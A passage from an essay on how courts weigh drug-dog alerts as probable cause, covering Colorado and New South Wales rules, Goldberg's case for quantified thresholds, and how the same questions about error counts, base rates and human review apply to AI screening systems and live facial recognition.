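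Colorado, where adults may possess small amounts of marijuana, restricts dog sniffs more than the federal courts do. Its Supreme Court held in *People v. McKnight* (2019) that a sniff by a dog trained to detect marijuana is a search under the state constitution. Police there need probable cause before they use such a dog, so they cannot rely on its alert to establish probable cause.

### An alert that needs support

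In New South Wales, a dog's alert alone is not grounds for a search, and officers should first question the person. If they do this carefully, the conversation acts as a second test. The find rate in the first two years of the state's dog law was about 26%. If evasive answers were three times as common among people carrying drugs as among others, an evasive answer would raise the chance of a find from 26% to about 51%. A convincing answer could lower it enough for officers to let the person go.

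In those two years, however, police searched almost everyone the dogs picked out, so the questioning could have cleared very few people. A rule that an alert needs support makes a difference only if some alerts end without a search, and a department can easily count those.

The state's Law Enforcement (Powers and Responsibilities) Act 2002 also sets a stricter test for strip searches. Outside a police station, police may strip search someone only if the seriousness and urgency of the circumstances make it necessary. An alert gives no information about either, and cannot show, for example, whether a person is carrying one tablet or a hundred.

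### Whether probable cause should have a number

The US Supreme Court has called probable cause "incapable of precise definition or quantification into percentages", but Goldberg argued in 2013 that courts should set a minimum percentage when suspicion comes mainly from a dog or a machine. An officer who saw a suspect throw away a gun can describe what happened, and a judge can question the officer. But an officer cannot tell by watching a dog whether a particular alert is correct. The same is true of a fingerprint match or a facial recognition alert, so the court needs error rates.

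Goldberg would not require such figures for informants or for officers' own observations. For example, an officer may have good reason to believe an informant who has been unreliable in the past, but nobody can judge a dog's credibility by talking to it.

One of her examples is Moose, a drug dog that was training at a storage facility when he alerted on a unit in which police had hidden nothing. The police sought a warrant based on the alert and the tenant's earlier drug convictions. The strength of that evidence depends on Moose's error rate and how many units he had sniffed. If he had sniffed 200 clean units with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about two false alerts would be expected. The police would then have to rely largely on the tenant's record to distinguish a real find from a chance alert.

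The current standard also leaves judges unsure how much to defer to the police. Goldberg imagines a judge who puts the chance of finding evidence at 35% but accepts that a reasonable officer could put it at 60%. The case law does not settle whether that judge should issue the warrant.

Goldberg cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who argues that quantifying probable cause would undermine judges' intuition and make their decisions less accurate. A judge who hears that a dog is right 55% of the time may give that figure too much weight and neglect the driver's behaviour, for which no figure exists.

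Choosing the right record is also difficult. Suppose a dog's alerts are right 90% of the time on 50 cars that officers strongly suspected and 30% of the time on 50 cars they had stopped for minor faults. Its overall rate is 60%, which is too low for the first group and too high for the second. Goldberg recognises this problem and recommends separate records for each officer, but rates from smaller groups are less certain. Richard Myers, another scholar she cites, concludes that an alert should never be enough without some knowledge of the odds before the alert.

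A court has better reason to require the counts than to fix a minimum percentage. In Dusty's case, the counts alone were enough to show that the 70% figure was wrong. They would also have shown that more than a third of the places he sniffed held drugs, a rate a judge could compare with the stop in question. A fixed minimum would make decisions more consistent, but it would also reward departments for leaving failed searches out of their records.

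### Benchmarks, records and AI alerts

*Harris* concerns dogs, and its presumption does not automatically extend to software. If a court did extend it, a vendor might offer a benchmark score in place of a certificate. Like a dog's certificate, a benchmark score does not include the base rate where police or companies use the system. It can also go out of date faster. As described earlier, one rented model's false-alarm rate doubled between May and September 2026.

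The objections that *Harris* allows a defendant to raise against a dog translate fairly well into questions about an AI system.

| Objection to a dog's alert | Equivalent question about an AI alert |
|---|---|
| The certification standard is too lax | Did the benchmark include enough harmless cases, including ones that closely resemble the target? |
| The dog or handler did poorly in the test | What were the error counts at the threshold now in use? |
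| The dog has a poor record in the field | How many past alerts did reviewers confirm? |
| The officer cued the dog | Did the reviewer know the score, or why the person was already under suspicion? |
| The team was working in unfamiliar conditions | Has the operator changed the model, the camera, the language or the kind of user since the test? |

Kagan's reasons for distrusting field records are much weaker for an AI system that screens stored text. An operator can look for misses by checking a random sample of conversations that the system didn't flag. The flagged text also stays on file, while a drug may be gone before anyone searches for it. Reviewers may disagree about whether a conversation counts as misuse, but they can all read the same text. Field records for an AI system can therefore be better evidence than a benchmark, which is the reverse of the Court's ranking for dogs.

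Those records help a defendant only if the defence can see them, and US courts have disagreed about whether it should see a dog's records. According to Pollis, one federal appeals court has recognised that the right to challenge a dog means little without access to its records, while another has refused a request for them. In *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton*, Bevan (2026) recalls that Idaho's Supreme Court upheld a order in 2023 requiring the prosecution to hand over material on the past performance of a dog called Edo. The court held only that the trial judge had not abused his discretion, so the decision does not give every defendant a right to such records.

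Most of the calculations in this field require only counts of alerts, confirmed alerts and checked non-alerts. An AI vendor may object that error records would reveal trade secrets, but these counts reveal very little about how a system works.

The contraband exception in *Place* would be a poor fit for many AI screens. A dog that detects only illegal drugs reveals nothing lawful, at least in theory. In *Caballes*, the Supreme Court distinguished the dog from a thermal camera pointed at a house, because the camera could detect lawful activity. A government program that reads private messages for signs of a planned attack looks more like the camera, because it will also flag lawful messages from novelists and chemistry teachers.

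The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so it does not stop a private company from screening its own users or closing their accounts. The difference between investigating a user and penalizing them still matters, because if a flag automatically triggers a ban, every false alarm results in one. A company can instead treat the flag as a reason to read the conversation and base any ban on what the reviewer finds.

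### Human review and the English ruling

In 2026, an English court upheld the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition. The force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports that the court found the policy compatible with human rights law and its safeguards clear, precise and effective. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, said that trained officers review every alert before anyone acts on it, and that none of the previous year's 12 false alerts had led to an arrest. Officers may still have stopped and questioned some of the people wrongly flagged.

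According to the Met, the ruling concerns the rules for using the cameras, including checks that each use is proportionate. *Harris* concerned a narrower question, whether one dog's alert justified one search. A lawful policy for scanning a crowd does not settle how likely it must be that a particular match is correct before an officer may arrest someone.

Review works well for facial recognition because the officer has information that the software did not use. The officer can compare the two photographs, speak to the person and ask for identification. A dog handler has no comparable way to check an odour and usually has to search the car to find out whether the alert was correct.

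The value of a review also depends on how many alerts the reviewer rejects. Suppose a screen raises 1,000 alerts, of which 270 are right. A careful reviewer who keeps 95% of the right alerts and rejects 90% of the false ones passes on about 257 right alerts and 73 false ones, so 78% of the alerts passed on are right. If the reviewer approves everything, that share stays at 27%.

More than 99% of the Met's alerts are right, so its officers have few mistakes to catch. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that human review works when most alerts are false. Reviewers would then have to reject alert after alert without losing concentration. Before relying on review to justify a penalty, an operator should add known false alarms to the queue and count how many the reviewers reject.
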